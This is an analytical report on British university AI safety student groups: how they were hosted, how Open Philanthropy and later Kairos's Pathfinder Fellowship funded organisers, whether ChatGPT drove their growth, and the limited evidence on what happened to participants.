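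### Inside another society, or separate

Students at Warwick, and apparently at Bristol, started their AI safety programmes inside an EA group, which gives a programme a committee and members from the first day. Warwick's AI safety officers are part of a larger committee that can look for replacements if they leave, which may be one reason the programme has lasted. But within an EA group, AI safety has to compete with other causes, and students who dislike EA may stay away. Warwick's partnership with Warwick AI, a general AI society, probably reduced the second problem, because that society could bring in students who came to write code.

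A general AI society offers a larger technical audience, as Oxford's founders found in 2022. But its members have mostly joined to use or build AI, and safety can easily remain a side interest, as it was on Warwick AI's summit programme. When Oxford's safety team left its host to become OAISI, it argued that people working on AI safety in Oxford would benefit from an organisation dedicated to supporting research and education in the field.

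Durham and Cardiff have AI safety societies separate from effective altruism (EA) societies, and the groups at St Andrews and Nottingham seem to have been separate too. Their organisers could choose the name and programme, and did not have to explain effective altruism first. Most of these groups started after the EA programmes of 2022. By then, students could get courses, exercises and hackathons from elsewhere, so they needed a host society less.

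Independent groups are more vulnerable when their organisers graduate. Durham's two PhD researchers may reduce that risk, since a doctorate usually lasts three years or more. The St Andrews hub had three founders and no larger society supporting it, and about two years after its launch it was missing from the students' union list. With so few groups to compare, this could as easily be due to bad luck as to starting independently.

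## Money for organisers since 2025, and the evidence on growth and results

Students outside London who wanted money for a group mostly applied directly to Open Philanthropy. In mid-2022 it took over the funding of university organisers from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and called its scheme the University Organizer Fellowship. Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy wrote in the announcement that the organisation would fund a much wider range of groups than CEA had, including AI safety groups. The scheme paid organisers for their time and covered group expenses such as food.

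By April 2024 Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.9 million for organisers around the world. Its list of places includes 14 UK universities, among them Warwick, Durham, St Andrews and Bristol. It did not say how much went to each university, or whether the organisers there ran an EA group or an AI safety group, so outsiders cannot work out how much British AI safety groups received.

At the end of 2024 Open Philanthropy handed the funding of EA groups back to CEA and stopped offering pay to undergraduates. British undergraduate organisers had typically received £15 to £19 an hour for work that volunteers do in most student societies. In *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, Rose (2024) wrote that paid organisers reported more motivation and longer hours, and that some could not have organised without the money. But organisers also said that other students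 often disapproved of the payments, or that they avoided mentioning that they were paid. Rose called the decision difficult, and thought that people who had unusual ideas to explain should not also have to defend their pay.

Several readers objected. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which runs the web forum LessWrong, argued that if paying organisers was good value, stopping for the sake of appearances wasted money and would lose more respect in the long run. Zach Stein-Perlman replied that Open Philanthropy had counted reputation as part of the value, so it had not compromised any principle. Another commenter, David T, pointed out that paid organisers may do more work than volunteers and still be worse value. A commenter named Jason objected on practical grounds that unpaid organising favours students with family money, and that it is useful experience for jobs that are hard to get. He suggested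 stipends for those in financial need. The scheme that followed pays only graduate students, so his objection still applies to undergraduates.

On 22 July 2025 Open Philanthropy handed over the funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos, a non-profit founded in 2024. Kairos already ran a mentoring scheme for organisers, the Fieldbuilder Support Program (FSP). In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025), Covarrubias and Topaz explained that Kairos's new programme, Pathfinder, replaced both FSP and the University Organizer Fellowship, and that they expected to fund groups at about the same level as before. Open Philanthropy said its view of student groups had not changed, but that organisers benefited from more active support than it had been able to give.

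Pathfinder accepts only groups focused on AI safety or AI policy, and EA groups have to apply to CEA instead. Warwick's programme is part of an EA group, so it would presumably need funding from CEA, while Durham's society could apply to Pathfinder. This gives organisers another reason to set up AI safety groups separately from EA groups.

### What an organiser applies for

According to Kairos' *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*, applicants must help lead a university AI safety group or plan to found one, and must know enough to explain the main worries about AI to a beginner. In the autumn 2026 application form, Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, each organiser answers written questions and records answers to two more, which takes about an hour in total. Kairos planned to decide within a week of the deadline.

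Successful applicants get a mentor, who has usually organised a university group for at least a year. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* asks mentors to hold three weekly one-hour calls and then keep in touch monthly or bimonthly. Fellows can also attend workshops, talk to other organisers and use a library of articles on running a group.

Each group starts with $500, and the organiser then draws up a longer-term budget with the mentor's help. Under the previous scheme, groups commonly asked Open Philanthropy for $2,000 to $10,000 a year. Much of this kind of money goes on meals. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes the first year of a group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Canada, which its organisers, Lucy and Josh, prepared for through FSP. They spent most of their budget on food, at 10 to 13 Canadian dollars for a basic dinner.

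Few student groups are legal entities, and recognition by a university does not make them one, so they cannot easily receive a grant. Kairos therefore uses fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing non-profit handles a group's money. The sponsor is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which is American. Organisers get a card with a spending limit and use it to pay for things like rooms or pizza. Previously the money went into an organiser's own bank account, which complicated their taxes and made the spending harder to track. A group that is a legal entity receives an ordinary grant.

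Only graduate students can get a stipend, and Kairos chooses which of them receive one. For spring 2026 it asked how many graduate organisers would spend at least 15 hours a week on their group, not counting research. At Open Philanthropy's earlier UK guide rate of £18 to £23 an hour, 15 hours would come to £270 to £345 a week, though Kairos may have set different rates.

Experienced organisers who don't need a mentor can apply at any time of year for a Pathfinder Support Grant, which covers a group's general budget or a single activity such as a hackathon. In Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, applicants set out their goals for the term, attach a budget and state whether Kairos may share their details with organisations that are recruiting. They can refuse without harming their chances. Kairos hopes that organisers will enter the field themselves as well as recruit others.

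### British organisers and the later rounds

The autumn 2025 round had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. Kairos gave these totals on its homepage but did not break them down by country, so the number of British fellows is unknown.

Organisers from at least two UK universities have taken part in Kairos' schemes. In a testimonial published by Kairos, Theo at Durham said it was "incredibly valuable" to get personal feedback over several weeks, from the first idea for an activity to its evaluation. James at Oxford praised FSP's organisation and communication, but his testimonial is not evidence that Oxford used Pathfinder. Kairos picked both testimonials to attract applicants, and neither mentions money.

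In 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos said Pathfinder had grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. The grant also pays for research mentoring, workshops and new projects, so it is a poor measure of spending on student groups. Kairos planned to fund regional organisers who would each serve several groups, much as Arcadia Impact's staff did in London.

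Kairos was also funding a search for students who might start new groups. The priority list in Chin and Rodskog (2026), *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, contains only American universities. Chin told a reader that the project was likely to expand worldwide and was already open to suggestions from other countries.

### How far ChatGPT explains the growth

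The earliest records of the groups at Durham, St Andrews, Bristol, Nottingham and Cardiff all date from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Joe Hardie of Arcadia told Gaspar that AI safety had been a fairly niche subject a few years earlier, with little media attention, and that systems like ChatGPT had made AI much more visible. His account only partly supports the idea that ChatGPT drove the growth, because he was explaining why experienced professionals had become interested.

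The evidence about students in Canada is better. UBC's founders had hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety, and about 50 people joined their programmes in the first year. Lucy and Josh thought one reason was that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were becoming popular when they started. They also mentioned the university's size and its students' concern about bias and discrimination.

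But students were also interested before ChatGPT's release. Oxford's founders reported in *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* that between 24 and 73 people came to each of their nine talks, which were all held before the release. The number of groups worldwide was already rising in 2022, and Open Philanthropy had begun paying organisers by the middle of that year.

Money and ready-made courses kept spreading after ChatGPT's release, which makes its effect hard to isolate. By April 2024 Open Philanthropy had supported organisers at Durham, St Andrews and Bristol, though the support may have been for effective altruism (EA) groups. In 2025 AI Safety Collab offered local groups an eight-week course with templates, training for discussion leaders and help with publicity. Organisers' time also matters. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, one reading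 group of about 15 students grew into two large organisations in three months, while several organisers worked on them almost full-time.

ChatGPT probably did more to increase attendance than to produce organisers. Students who had used a chatbot needed less persuading that AI was important, but somebody still had to start the group, which was far easier in 2024 than in 2021. Some of the new attendees may not have cared about safety. In *I made an AI safety fellowship. What I wish I knew*, an organiser recalled that many people joined out of an interest in AI and did not know why safety mattered.

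News about AI can raise applications. Kairos reported in 2026 that its research mentoring programme had received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and that many people mentioned recent events such as Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic. Many of the extra applications were weak. Comparing sign-ups before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would be the simplest test of its effect, but no UK group seems to have published those figures.

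### Counting the groups

The figures from 2022 and 2025 measure different things, so they can't be combined into one trend. The 2022 totals of 16 and then about 30 are counts of active groups, mostly EA ones. Pathfinder's figures cover people whom Kairos selected for one scheme. They leave out EA groups and organisers who took only a Support Grant, but can include people who had not yet founded a group. The difference between 30 and 51 therefore doesn't show that the number of groups rose by 70%.

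Public lists also miss many groups. A commenter on *AISafety.community*, a post introducing a list of AI safety communities, had collected about 40 university groups and said most had no public online presence.

On 30 March 2026, AISafety.com's directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, listed four active groups based at British universities. It rated the groups at Oxford, Cambridge and Durham "very active" and the one at Edinburgh "active", and marked Safe AI London as inactive. Bryce Robertson, who helps to maintain AISafety.com, has described a plan to check the whole list every three months.

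Even so, the directory left out NAISI at Nottingham and the EA group at Warwick, which both offered courses that spring. Adding them brings the total to six. Cardiff's society would make it seven, and BAISC at Bristol would make it eight if it was still active.

The comparable number for 2022 is also about six, counting the five British groups on the organiser's list and Edinburgh. The net increase may therefore have been only one or two groups. Imperial and LSE were on the 2022 list but not in the 2026 directory, so new groups elsewhere partly made up for London activity that had ended or become harder to find. The count is rough, and a few unlisted groups would change it considerably.

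### What happened to participants

UK groups have mostly published attendance figures and anecdotes. The Oxford group's founders came closest to showing an effect, reporting that at least two people at a machine learning training camp run by Redwood Research in summer 2022 had never heard of AI safety or EA before coming to the group's events that spring. The group probably introduced them to the subject, but they might have found it without the group, and attending a training camp doesn't show that they went on to a career in the field.

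Attendance is weak evidence because people may come for free food. UBC's technical course kept an unusually high share of its participants, and the founders suspected this was because few other clubs there served free meals.

More detailed figures come from North America. Organisers at Georgia Tech said that about 15 of the 33 people who took their course in early 2022 now planned to work in AI safety. They did not report how many had planned to do so before the course, and people often don't follow through on plans made at the end of a course. About 30 of the 33 had had no previous contact with the university's EA group, so the course reached new people.

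The same university later had firmer results. Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative counted more than 15 members who obtained AI safety roles in the 2025/26 academic year, which it called an outlier. It advised other groups to look for talented people in the introductory fellowship and spend a lot of organisers' time on them. That may be good advice, but it makes the group's effect harder to judge, because the students it picked were the most likely to succeed anyway.

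At the first and last of seven sessions, UBC's organisers asked participants to rate anonymously, from 1 to 5, how far they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The mean rose from 3.41 to 3.69 and the median stayed at 3.5. Lucy and Josh knew of about seven former participants who now worked in AI safety, and guessed that the group had influenced at least some of those decisions. Josh had expected many more. He had believed that strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to change many students' plans, and took the survey as evidence against this.

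Even the small rise may not be real, because 22 people answered the first time and only 16 the second, and the less committed may have stopped coming. The mean would have risen from 3.41 to 3.69 without anyone changing their mind if the same 16 people had answered both times and the other six had started with an average of about 2.7. Other courses have this problem too. AI Safety Collab reported a completion rate of 63% and a satisfaction score of 8.9 out of 10, and if the score came mainly from people who finished, it overstates how much all participants liked the course.

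Self-selection also makes a course's effect hard to measure. People who apply for a course on AI safety are already more interested than most students, and some would have entered the field without it. To find out what the course added, organisers would need to follow similar people who did not take it. UBC had 58 applications in its first term and accepted 32. A group with more applicants than places could draw lots among equally suitable applicants and ask all of them a year later what they were doing. None of these groups appears to have tried this, perhaps because volunteers would rather spend their time teaching.

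The funders' evidence has the same gap. Kairos identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. It searched for them with an AI agent and then checked each case by hand, so the number may be sound. Kairos believes it deserves much of the credit, partly because many of these people had not dealt with any other AI safety programme, but it admits this is difficult to establish. The 80 include people from its research programme, and Kairos gives no separate number for Pathfinder or the UK.

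Chin and Rodskog cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. This is good evidence that groups matter to people who enter the field, but the survey leaves out everyone who attended a group and then did something else, so it can't show how often groups have this effect.

### One funder, and students who leave

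Hardie thought well of Open Philanthropy but told Gaspar that relying so heavily on one funder was a big risk, because its priorities might change. Undergraduate organisers everywhere had already lost access to new stipends at once when Open Philanthropy changed its policy. Passing the grants to Kairos did not spread the risk, since Kairos also depends on Coefficient Giving, though the two-year commitment makes a sudden stop less likely. Arcadia wanted other funders too, but Gaspar doubted that organisations could diversify much until another major philanthropist appeared. Small student groups are less exposed than Arcadia, because they can run a reading group with free materials and without providing dinner.

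Losing organisers may be the greater danger for them. DavidNash and lynn (2022) noted in *EA Landscape in the UK* that the most active student EA groups changed from year to year. UBC's founders knew from the beginning that they would soon graduate, but still found it hard to choose successors. Only one participant from their first term wanted to lead discussions in the second. They eventually handed the group over, and they advise others to look for successors early and write down how each job works. Mentors and shared guides can preserve some of that knowledge, but a group still needs a student who is willing to take over.

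UBC's founders also disagreed with their members about what the group should teach. They had advertised it as covering everything from deepfakes to human extinction, but most members wanted to discuss the harms AI was already causing. Lucy and Josh later concentrated on extreme risks, and they advise groups that want this focus to start small and establish it before expanding. That would prevent the disagreement, but it would also leave a new group with fewer members inclined to question whether extreme risks deserve the most attention.
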